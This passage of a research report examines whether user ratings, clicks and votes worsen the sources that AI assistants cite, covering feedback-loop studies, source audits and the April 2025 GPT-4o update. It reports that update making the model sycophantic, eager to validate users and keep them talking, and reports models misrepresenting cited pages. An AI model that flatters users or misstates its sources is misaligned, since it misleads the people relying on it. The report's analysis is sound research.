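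Hou and colleagues then introduced errors into the reference lists in ResearchQA without changing the answers. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles made every judge less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Attaching each title to another paper's web address had a smaller effect, between 2 and 4 points, which was significant for only two of the four judges. For someone trying to check a claim, a link to the wrong paper is among the worst of these errors. The judges also penalized a wrong year in the past more than an impossible year in the future, so they were not just checking whether the reference made sense.

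Hou and colleagues recommend giving raters explicit criteria for judging citations, along with tools that show the relevant passage. Both would reduce the credit problem, since a rating of the citations can't be mistaken for a rating of the tone.

### Training on preferences about citations alone

Ando and Harada (2026) asked raters a question that narrow in an experiment in Japan, reported in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*. They showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which sentence in each pair needed a citation more. After removing broken sentences, they had 2,596 pairs.

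People most often wanted citations for medical statements, which they chose over vague ones 75.9% of the time. Eleven language models made the same choice as the person 50% to 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models too often chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had labeled "Citation needed". People chose these sentences 58.7% of the time and Llama 70B chose them 74.8% of the time, probably because such labels are common in training data. Most models also chose sentences containing numbers less often than people did. A vitamin D dose is both medical and numerical, so the preference for citing medical statements would conflict with the models' tendency to pass over numerical ones.

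Ando and Harada trained five models on about half of the pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that adjusts a model to favour the chosen option without building a separate reward model. The models' agreement with people on the remaining pairs rose by an average of 5.76% relative to each model's starting level. The smallest model, Llama 1B, gained 11.8%, rising from chance level to roughly 56% agreement. Mistral Large gained 9.7%, while Llama 70B lost 1.6% and Mistral Small lost 0.2%.

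These gains are modest, and each pair reflects one person's opinion, which limits how well any model could score. But they show that about 1,200 choices can shift a model's judgment of where a citation belongs. The experiment didn't test which source to cite. The closest evidence on that is the earlier experiment by Song and colleagues, in which models learned to prefer a source that more often accompanied the better item. Together, the two experiments make it plausible that ordinary ratings could shape both where models place citations and which sources they cite, but both used training data far cleaner than thumbs-up ratings.

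### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented case of ratings changing a consumer assistant, the assistant became more sycophantic. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

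Giving more weight to thumbs-up ratings can change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on thumbs-up ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. OpenAI hasn't published its weights. It says the feedback signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

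Ratings then influenced the decision to release the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tried them on some of its users in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

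The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI's managers sided with the users, a decision the company later called wrong. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not told its hands-on testers to look for it.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The previous version also had the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI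 kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The case shows that a signal from ratings can alter a model's behaviour in a way its developer didn't intend, and that a developer can release a popular version despite experts' doubts. OpenAI documented only flattery, so the case isn't evidence about sources. To check whether the same signal also moved citations from guidelines to forums, OpenAI could have given both versions the same retrieved pages and compared the links in their answers.

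Selecting a version by its ratings also makes the credit problem harder. A reward model learns from many thousands of pairs of answers, and some of those pairs will differ in warmth but cite similar sources. A company that compares five versions has only five combinations of tone, length and citation habits to choose from. If users prefer the friendliest version and it also happens to cite the most forum threads, the company selects both traits together.

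### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery, which users tend to tire of, but it would do less to reduce errors they never notice.

In its fuller account, published on May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to change its release process. It said it would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Neither account mentions a test of which sources the model cites.

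User response still mattered to OpenAI after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The model was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the company looks at whether people return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

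In December 2025, Altman ordered employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professional evaluations of answers, according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. They report that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told them that the increase in daily users had been a "'wow' bump". They don't say how OpenAI planned to use the signals or whether they would affect web search.

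Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, quotes Altman as writing in the same memo that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena, which scores models by users' choices between two answers. LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is the site where Miroyan and colleagues collected their votes. A company competing for first place there has a reason to offer the long, heavily cited answers that those voters favoured, even if it never trains a model on the votes.

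## When does ranking by popularity reinforce itself?

People can only click or rate what a system shows them. If the system uses those clicks and ratings to decide what to show next, its earlier choices affect the data it learns from, creating a feedback loop. This loop can keep a weaker source ahead of a better one for a long time, but popularity can also help good sources rise. The outcome depends mainly on how much attention the top-ranked source gets and how well people can judge what they see.

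### Two sources and 100 users

Suppose two websites, A and B, answer the vitamin D question. A satisfies 60% of the people who examine it and B satisfies 50%, and each satisfied person leaves one click. B is older and starts at the top of the results, where 80 of every 100 users examine it. Only 20 examine A, which starts in second place.

| | B examined | B gains | A examined | A gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
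| Results page with B on top | 80 | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Equal exposure | 50 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Assistant that reads only the top source | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A search engine that ranks by total clicks would keep B on top for the next 100 users, and after ten such rounds B would lead by 400 clicks to 120. With equal exposure, A would win, because it satisfies 60% of its readers and B satisfies 50%. B's lead lasts as long as the top place gets more than about 54.5% of the attention, which is enough to offset A's higher satisfaction rate. With an 80–20 split, A could catch up only if its satisfaction rate were more than four times B's, which is impossible when B satisfies half its readers.

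The search engine can escape this loop by correcting for position bias as described earlier, dividing each source's clicks by the number of people who examined it. That gives 40/80 = 50% for B and 12/20 = 60% for A, so A moves to the top. The correction can't help an assistant that reads only the top source. All 100 users get an answer based on B, and 50 of them are satisfied. A's record stays at 0 out of 0, so its merit remains unknown however many people use the assistant.

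### Laboratory experiments with songs and pictures

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) describe the best-known laboratory test, an online music market called Music Lab, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Its 14,341 participants, who came mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the band and song names, while others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight "worlds", each with its own download counts. Every song started with zero downloads, so the worlds could differ only through chance and people influencing one another.

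Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, once with the songs in a randomly ordered grid and once in a column ordered from most to least downloaded. Both times, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds, where people saw download counts, than in the group that saw no counts. The inequality was greater when songs were ranked by downloads, although the change from a grid to a column may also have contributed. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts.

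Popularity still reflected what people liked. The songs that did best without download counts never did very badly when counts were shown, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The researchers measured a song's quality by how often people downloaded it when they saw no counts, so "quality" here means taste. Unlike a taste in songs, a belief about a safe dose of vitamin D can be wrong even if most people hold it.

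*Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment closer to the two-source example, because it gave the weaker songs an undeserved lead. The researchers created this lead by inverting the songs' true popularity in a music market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not become self-fulfilling for the market as a whole. A false start can therefore distort a ranking without permanently determining it.

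Popularity ranking can also favour a whole group of items because the group is small. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) explains this with a model in which some people prefer one kind of item, some prefer another and some have no preference. Suppose 30 people want dog pictures and 30 want cat pictures, and the list has 3 dogs and 17 cats. Each dog picture gets about ten clicks and each cat picture fewer than two. The dogs rise to the top, where people with no preference click on them too.

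In a test of the model, 786 people recruited online each chose one of 20 pictures to view and rate. The dog pictures started at the bottom of the list. For some groups the order stayed fixed, and for others the most-clicked pictures moved up.

| Dog pictures in the list | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order | Share of clicks on dogs, ranked by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
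| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% |

Under popularity ranking, three dog pictures together drew more clicks than 17. The result for eight dog pictures does not fit this trend, probably because that group happened to include more dog lovers (64 of 99 people, compared with 56 of 101 in the group with three). When Germano and colleagues simulated groups with the same mix of people, the dog pictures' share of clicks fell steadily from 75% with three pictures to 47% with 17.

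If a dozen health agencies publish the same advice on vitamin D, they divide the clicks of everyone who wants official guidance. If only one page recommends very high doses, it gets all the clicks from people who want to read that, so it may outrank each agency. Germano and colleagues warn that removing some unreliable sites could increase total traffic to unreliable sites, because fewer of them would then divide the same audience. The effect can also help a reliable page, such as the only official page among many shops.

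The experiment also shows that popularity ranking does not always keep the initial top options on top. The dog pictures climbed from the bottom because 55% of participants called themselves dog people, and many of them scrolled past the first few options to find a dog. In the two-source example, A gets too few visitors to climb this way.

### Field data on web pages

Cho and Roy (2004) looked for evidence that popularity reinforces itself on the real web in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*. They downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and counted the links to 7.8 million pages that appeared in both snapshots. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none.

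These data show that popular pages became more popular, but not that search engines were the cause. People who only follow links from page to page also reach well-linked pages more often. Cho and Roy couldn't observe a web without search engines, so they compared two mathematical models. In one, people find pages only by following links, and visits are proportional to a page's popularity. In the other, people find pages only through a search engine that ranks by popularity. They estimated from real data that clicks fall with rank and that rank depends on popularity as follows:

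visits ∝ rank^(−3/2) and rank ∝ popularity^(−3/2), so visits ∝ popularity^(9/4)

A page nine times as popular as another would get nine times as many visits in the model without search, but 140 times as many in the model with search. Cho and Roy then modeled an excellent new page that only one user in 100 million liked at first. It became popular in under 25 units of time without search and in 1,650 with it, about 66 times as long. The figure of 66 comes from a model in which everyone uses one search engine and sees the same list in the same order.

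In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) checked the prediction against real traffic. For each of 28,164 sites, they compared the number of incoming links with visits by people who had installed a toolbar from Alexa, a web traffic measurement company. Over much of the range, visits grew roughly in proportion to links^0.8, so a site with ten times as many links had about six times as many visits. The model without search predicts ten times as many visits, and Cho and Roy's formula predicts 178 times as many.

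Fortunato and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of people's searches. A page with few links can still rank first for a specific query, such as one about vitamin D and kidney stones, because few other pages match it. When they added the range of real queries to the search model, it closely reproduced the traffic data. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible, such as that good search engines make people less inclined to link to sites that are already popular.

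The two results are less contradictory than they look because they differ in scope. Cho and Roy describe their model as applying to the pages returned for one query, such as "XML", while Fortunato and colleagues measured traffic from all sources, including every query. A popular page could hold first place for "vitamin D dose" for years even if search engines spread traffic more evenly over the web as a whole. Both studies concern popularity measured by links, so they are only indirect evidence about rankings that learn from clicks, where the loop is shorter because a visitor doesn't have to create a link.

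### When popularity improves quality in simulations

Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, simulated a market to find out when popularity is a useful guide. It had 1,000 items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. At each step, a user chose an item either by quality or by popularity. When the choice was by popularity, the chance of choosing an item depended on its rank:

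P(item at rank r) ∝ r^(−α)

The exponent α measures how strongly people favor items at the top of the list. If α is 0, they choose at random from the whole list. If α is 1, they choose the top item twice as often as the second. If α is 2, they choose it four times as often, as in the two-source example.

When users chose only by quality, the average quality of their choices was 0.67. When they chose only by popularity, it was 0.5, no better than chance. Mixing the two helped only in a narrow range. When α, which measures how quickly attention falls with rank, was around 1, the best results came when about 30% of choices followed popularity. With a lower α, popularity mostly added noise. With a higher α, the ranking settled before users had tried enough items to correct early accidents. Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that platforms measure α and adjust the weight of popularity accordingly.

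In *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful result with a different model. They assumed that people have time to compare only a random subset of items but can identify the best one in it. Careless use of popularity could still keep good items low in the ranking. But if the ranking used popularity wisely, even a small effort by users to judge quality made the popularity order match the quality order exactly.

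Both models assume that people can recognize quality when they choose independently. People who ask about a vitamin D dose usually can't, so more exploration by users may not be enough to correct the ranking for such questions.

### Recommenders that learn from their own effects

A recommender system chooses items for each user, such as films or news, often without a query. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when such a system learns from choices that its own recommendations influenced. They created communities of 100 users with fixed preferences and added new items in every round. They then measured how alike the users' choices became:

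overlap = items both users chose ÷ items either user chose

They compared this overlap with that of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences. When they trained a recommender only once, users briefly became slightly too alike, then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained it every round, users became more alike than their preferences justified, and the effect kept growing without a matching gain in satisfaction. This happened with all four realistic designs they tested, and ranking by overall popularity had the strongest effect on the community as a whole. The worst-served users were generally those whose choices had been pushed closest to someone else's.

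Chaney and colleagues also point out that when a company checks for such loops by testing a new ranking on past user behaviour, the test favours rankings similar to the one in use when the data were collected. In the two-source example, if most of the recorded clicks were on B, a ranking with A on top would look like a mistake.

The search systems behind assistants also learn repeatedly from recent logs, as the court's account of RankEmbed shows. But in search, unlike in recommendation, people state what they want. According to Fortunato and colleagues, the variety of these queries weakens the loop on the web. The simulation had no queries, so it left this effect out.

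### What carries over to assistants

An assistant stands between the user and the sources, which changes each step of the loop:

| | Search engine | Recommender | Retrieval-backed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gives a source exposure | A high place on the page | Selection for a user | The model reads it, then cites it |
| What the system can learn from | Many clicks | Many views and choices | Few clicks and few ratings, mostly of whole answers |
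| Exposure of a low-ranked source | Small | Small or none | None, unless another query finds it |
| What can weaken the loop | Varied queries | New items, finds made elsewhere | Rewritten queries, more pages read |

Assistants draw far fewer clicks than ordinary search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed one month of browsing by 900 people in the United States. They clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to a results page with an AI Overview. At that rate, it would take about 4,000 visits for all the cited sources together to gain the 40 clicks that B gained from 100 users. Having fewer clicks slows both the growth of B's lead and A's recovery, and a ranking may keep relying on older clicks from ordinary search.

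The remaining clicks can still be informative. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) studied Asta, a set of AI tools for researchers. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on less than 2% of reports but clicked links on at least 15% of one tool's reports. In another tool, reports that a language model judged to be high quality had an average click rate of 5.5%, compared with 3.8% for those it judged to be low quality. These clicks are some evidence of the whole report's quality, but weaker evidence of whether one source in it was better than another.

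An assistant can also read many more pages than a person would. If it reads both A and B, B no longer gets most of the attention just because it is on top. But if the answer uses both and the user gives it a thumbs-up, a system like FLAIR gives both sources the same credit, so A's advantage of ten percentage points disappears from the data. A source just below the assistant's cut-off gets no exposure, whereas A still had 20 readers on the results page.

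Assistants also have more ways to find an overlooked source. Rathee and colleagues describe systems that rewrite the query, retrieve more documents, or search again when the model is uncertain. If A ranks second for "vitamin D dose", it may rank first for a follow-up query about older adults. Fortunato and colleagues' explanation suggests that such specific queries would spread exposure over more sources. But an assistant might also turn many differently worded questions into the same standard query, which could concentrate exposure on fewer sources.

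Field data give some support to the idea that assistants spread their citations. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that the most cited domain received less than 30% of the citations for about 95% of queries, and at least half for only 0.8%. So these systems rarely rely on one website for an answer, but they could still rely on the same dozen websites for most answers, which this measure wouldn't show.

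### Tests of loops in retrieval-backed systems

Some recent studies have simulated feedback loops in systems that retrieve documents, but the loops don't always involve users. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested what happens when a model reads articles based on its own earlier answers. They collected 1,019 questions, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, and started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round, a model answered each question ten times and expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, which were added to its sources or replaced them.

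In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In the Twitch example, ten answers initially named different sets of streamers, but after five rounds they all named the same ones. A single article by the model could start this process, because the model cited its own articles more often than the original pages, even when the researchers accounted for quality. Without such articles, the answers stayed varied.

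Druck and Smith, who work for Graphite Growth, included no new articles by people, and two of their three designs forced the model to read articles it had written. The results therefore don't predict how quickly real assistants would converge. But they show that a loop can form without clicks or ratings, so if assistants' answers narrowed, that alone wouldn't be evidence that user signals were the cause.

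*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about what causes citations to concentrate. It tested which scientific papers language models cite when every paper has the same random chance of being shown to them. The citations still concentrated on a few papers, and a fairer ranking would not remove that kind of concentration. In the two-source example, this would be like giving A and B equal exposure and finding that the model still cited B more often.

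Website owners can also be part of a loop. *CHASE* (2026) simulated 20 rounds in which page owners rewrote their pages to rank higher with a language model. The match between a page's rank and its independently judged quality fell in all six subject areas, but only by an average of 0.068 on a scale from −1 to 1.

A loop through users' behaviour is harder to test, because researchers outside a company can't change what its users see and then retrain the system on the results. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes simulation as the main method for studying long-term feedback when online experiments aren't feasible. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) found that a news recommender built on a language model may reproduce the popularity of past headlines. The loop would be complete if people's clicks on those headlines became training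 data, but the experiment did not include that step. A company could test the full loop with the Music Lab design, by running several copies of an assistant that start with the same documents and each learn only from their own users.

### Votes and Reddit Answers

Some of the best field evidence on how popularity affects an assistant comes from Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit's discussions and writes answers that quote them. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) wrote 10,000 questions based on real posts and submitted each three times. They compared the comments that Reddit Answers used with others in the same threads.

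A comment's score, based on users' votes, was the strongest predictor of whether the assistant selected it. The typical selected comment ranked above 91% of the comments in its thread, while the typical unselected one ranked above 45%. Ranking one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88, which would raise a 10% chance to about 24%. Selected comments also tended to be posted earlier, at a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Early comments have more time to collect votes, so posting early can raise a comment's score and, in turn, its chance of being used in the assistant's answers.

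The study is observational, and popular comments may simply answer the question better. Goyal and colleagues repeated the analysis using only direct replies to the post and tested how sensitive the result was to unmeasured factors. The link with popularity remained, but these checks can't fully separate popularity from usefulness.

Other results suggest that Reddit Answers doesn't keep returning the same few posts. The 1% of posts it reused most appeared in only 5.1% of answers to questions from large communities and 3.5% of those from small ones. For questions from large communities, two searches with the same wording returned exactly the same posts only 41.8% of the time. When the posts differed, the typical pair of searches shared about a quarter of their posts. This variation gives lower-ranked posts some chance exposure, which A never gets from an assistant that always reads the same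 top source.

A loop on Reddit would also affect some assistants much more than others. When Goyal and colleagues gave 1,000 of the questions to GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface, only 18 of 4,932 citations pointed to Reddit. But in the donated conversations, Reddit dominated the search results ChatGPT received. This may be because the ChatGPT app and the programming interface search differently, or because the models read Reddit pages without citing them.

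The audit covers only how votes affect answers. To measure how answers affect votes, researchers would have to track votes on the same comments before and after Reddit Answers quotes them. If readers rarely open the quoted comments, as with the sources in AI Overviews, those comments may gain few new votes. The loop would then be weak even though the assistant strongly favours already popular comments.

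## Have assistants' sources become worse, and are user signals the cause?

Recent audits have found many poor sources behind assistants' answers, but they don't show that the sources are getting worse or that clicks and ratings are responsible. Source-quality collapse means a lasting fall in the reliability of cited sources, caused by selecting them for popularity or appeal. To show this has happened, researchers would have to ask an assistant the same questions at several dates, judge its sources by the same standard each time, and find that they had become less reliable. They would also have to trace the fall to user signals and rule out other causes, such as a changed search index, a licensing deal with a publisher, or the model's own bias toward certain sources.

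A company could measure the effect of user signals by running two copies of its assistant and letting only one learn from users. Suppose 27% of each copy's citations go to unsuitable sources at the start. A year later, the figure is 33% for the copy that learns from users and 31% for the other. The first copy's figure rose by six percentage points, but four of those points would have come anyway, perhaps because the web changed, so user signals account for only two. An outsider who could test only the first copy would see the six-point rise but couldn't tell how much of it user signals caused.

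### How many cited sources are unsuitable

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, May 2026) comes closest to measuring reliability. The researchers took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and put them to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity within 15 days. They downloaded the cited pages where they could and checked 761,495 citations. Among other things, they checked whether the type of source suited the subject, since a personal blog may be fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Panels of specialists reviewed the scoring scheme, and a language model applied it. The model's scores agreed well with those of human annotators on samples.

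By this standard, 27.1% of citations went to unsuitable sources. For most models, the rate was nearly twice as high on subjects that affect health or money as on other subjects. Of all citations, 30.6% misrepresented the cited page. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources for 30.1% and misrepresented the source in 12.3%. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

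The suitability score is based on the type of source, not on whether the page is accurate. On a medical question, a specialist's blog with the correct vitamin D dose would fail, and an outdated official guideline would pass. The researchers also couldn't download the pages behind more than a third of the citations. Forums were especially likely to block downloads, so the true share of unsuitable sources may be higher.

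The audit narrows down the cause but doesn't identify it. The company behind a model accounted for 96% of the differences in how suitable the sources were. Models from the same company, which share a search system, chose similar types of source. For example, Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented far fewer pages than its ordinary model (18.0% against 34.1%), but their shares of unsuitable sources differed by less than two points. This suggests that the search system matters more than the model that writes the answer. But a search system includes an index, contracts with publishers and a ranking that may learn from clicks, and the audit can't separate their effects. Its 15 days of data also can't show a trend. Seo and colleagues have published their data, so others could ask the same questions later and compare the results.

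### Cited pages that barely affect the answer

A rise in poor citations would matter less if assistants made little use of the pages. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, tried to measure that use. Their April 2026 study covers 602 prompts and 21,143 citations from ChatGPT, Google's AI answers and Perplexity. It gives each cited page an influence score:

influence = 0.20 × min(mentions/3, 1) + 0.15 × (1 − position) + 0.20 × paragraphs + 0.25 × word similarity + 0.20 × phrase overlap

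Here "position" is where the answer first cites the page, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and "paragraphs" is the share of the answer's paragraphs that draw on the page. Suppose an answer about vitamin D cites the health agency's guideline three times, starting near the top (0.1), in three of five paragraphs, with a word similarity of 0.5 and a phrase overlap of 0.1. It also cites the forum thread once near the end (0.9), in one paragraph, with a similarity of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.02. The guideline scores 0.60 and the thread 0.18, while a simple count of sources would treat them as equal.

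ChatGPT cited the fewest pages, an average of 6.9 per prompt, but their average influence score was 0.27. Google cited 12.1 and Perplexity 16.4, both with average scores of about 0.06. The way the score is calculated may explain part of this gap, since an answer that cites many pages has fewer paragraphs for each. The score also doesn't show which page the model used when several have similar wording. It measures visibility and influence, not reliability, and the researchers make no claim about causes.

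Chinese platforms also often cite sources that they don't use in the answer. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, a July 2026 study by company researchers, analyzed 160,860 citations from the web and app versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. Nearly 40% of the citations did not appear in the body of the answer. An assistant's source list could therefore get worse while its answers stayed much the same, or the reverse.

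### What determines which pages get cited

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) examined causes more closely. They put 651 questions about US home internet service to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity from June 24 to September 21, 2026. They then repeated the questions through the programming interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini, which reveal the search queries each assistant writes. For ChatGPT, they could also see the full list of pages its search returned. They compared pages only with others on the same website, so a famous site's advantage wouldn't distort the results.

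ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had retrieved. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. How often the search retrieved a page and how high it ranked the page explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same site. The page's own features, such as its length and how well its title matched the questions, explained 2.8%.

These results are evidence against the simplest way clicks could affect ChatGPT's sources, in which it inherits a ranking shaped by the clicks of Google's or Bing's users. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were absent from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, and 99% from Bing's top 30. But clicks could still matter. About half of the pages came from websites that did appear in Google's top 50, and ChatGPT's ranking depends on signals that Chen and Koudas couldn't observe, which might include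 clicks by its own users. A mismatch with public search results also doesn't prove that clicks had no influence. Google grounds Gemini in its own search, yet 93% of the pages Gemini cited were missing from Google's top 50. FastSearch, the system that the US court described, learns from click logs but returns different results from ordinary Google Search.

On the Chinese platforms too, a combined rating of each site's performance in traditional search was only weakly associated with how much of a cited page the answer used. But the study covers only pages that the platforms had cited, so it can't show whether good search performance helped pages get cited. Many of the pages were new. Among those with a publication date, the estimated half-life was 39 days for time-sensitive questions and 68 days for others. Pages that recent have had little time to build up anything like the 13 months of click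 data that Google's Navboost keeps.

The model's own preferences are a competing explanation with experimental support. Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT's model, without search, which websites it would recommend. Those websites had 1.6 times the odds of being cited as others at the same search rank. Reddit threads had 0.3 times the odds, which may help explain why Reddit can dominate ChatGPT's search results but rarely be cited. In another experiment, they gave the model product descriptions under randomly assigned brand names and told it the names carried no information. The same description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. A model with such preferences could favour weak sources even if no ranking system had ever used clicks.

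The 90 days of data also show that an auditor could easily mistake ordinary turnover for decline. When the researchers compared ChatGPT's citations in two-week periods, adjacent periods shared 40% of the variation between pages, and periods ten weeks apart shared 14%. On the Chinese platforms, the app and web versions of the same assistant shared about half of their cited domains. Two audits a few months apart, or on different versions of an assistant, would therefore find different sources even if quality hadn't changed. Chen and Koudas did not score reliability, and they used small models (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) on commercial questions, so their percentages may not hold for health questions in the main apps.

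### What happens when a model sees a popularity figure

Audits can't isolate the effect of popularity, but experiments can, by changing only the number beside a source. Schuster and colleagues did this in the test mentioned earlier, in which 13 models tended to side with the newspaper or account that had the larger audience. The less popular newspapers had circulations of 100 to 5,000, and the more popular ones 25,000 to 600,000. When the researchers kept the numbers but labelled them "Article ID" instead of circulation, the preference disappeared. The models were therefore responding to popularity and not just to a large number.

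Another experiment found a much less consistent effect. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. One version replaced the outlets' names with credentials such as follower counts. Some models favoured sources with more followers and others favoured sources with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour fewer followers when asked about the sources directly, but more followers when it chose between stories.

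The two tests differ in ways that may explain their conflicting results. Schuster and colleagues asked which of two facts was right and compared fewer than 100 followers with at least 1,000, a stark contrast. Khan and colleagues asked about quality and used the credentials of established outlets, where even the smaller number may look respectable. Neither experiment varied upvotes, stars or view counts.

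An upvote is more like an endorsement than a follower. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that models revise their answers more often as more peers commit to a different one, although each additional peer adds less. But this effect may come from reading a claim more than once rather than from the number of people who agree with it. Schuster and colleagues tested one government source against two social media users who agreed with each other. When each user's claim appeared in its own table, all 13 models favored the users, with an average shift of 34 points. When one table named both users, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favored the government. Showing a single user's table twice produced a shift of 30 points. If this holds for web pages, a thread's vote count may matter less than whether two other retrieved pages copy its advice.

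Models can also favour popular things when they see no popularity figures. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when they answered wrongly, they tended to choose options whose Wikipedia pages get more views. This preference presumably comes from training data, in which popular subjects appear more often. Auditors could mistake it for the influence of clicks.

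Most of these models are older than the ones in current assistants, and newer models differ greatly in how they weigh sources. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had been right more often in the past. They then swapped the two track records and measured how the models' choices changed:

effect = P(choose B when B has the better record) − P(choose B when A has the better record)

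| Model | Correctly identified the source with the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but only some acted on that information. Track records had little effect on GPT-5.4, but whether the reports rested on independent evidence had a large effect (70.2 points). That factor hardly affected GPT-6 Sol (0.7 points), which shows that results from one model may not apply to its successor. The experiment didn't include popularity, so it can't show whether a large audience would outweigh a poor record.

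### Machine-written pages

Sources could also get worse because the web contains more text written by language models and search systems favour it. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, May 2026) checked how often four assistants cited such text when answering 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection tool classified about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as machine-written.

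They also used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the citations were. The index is 0 if every website receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one site receives nearly all of them.

| Assistant | Cited pages classified as machine-written | Concentration of citations (Gini) |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% | 0.492 |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 0.595 |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 0.563 |
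| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 0.648 |

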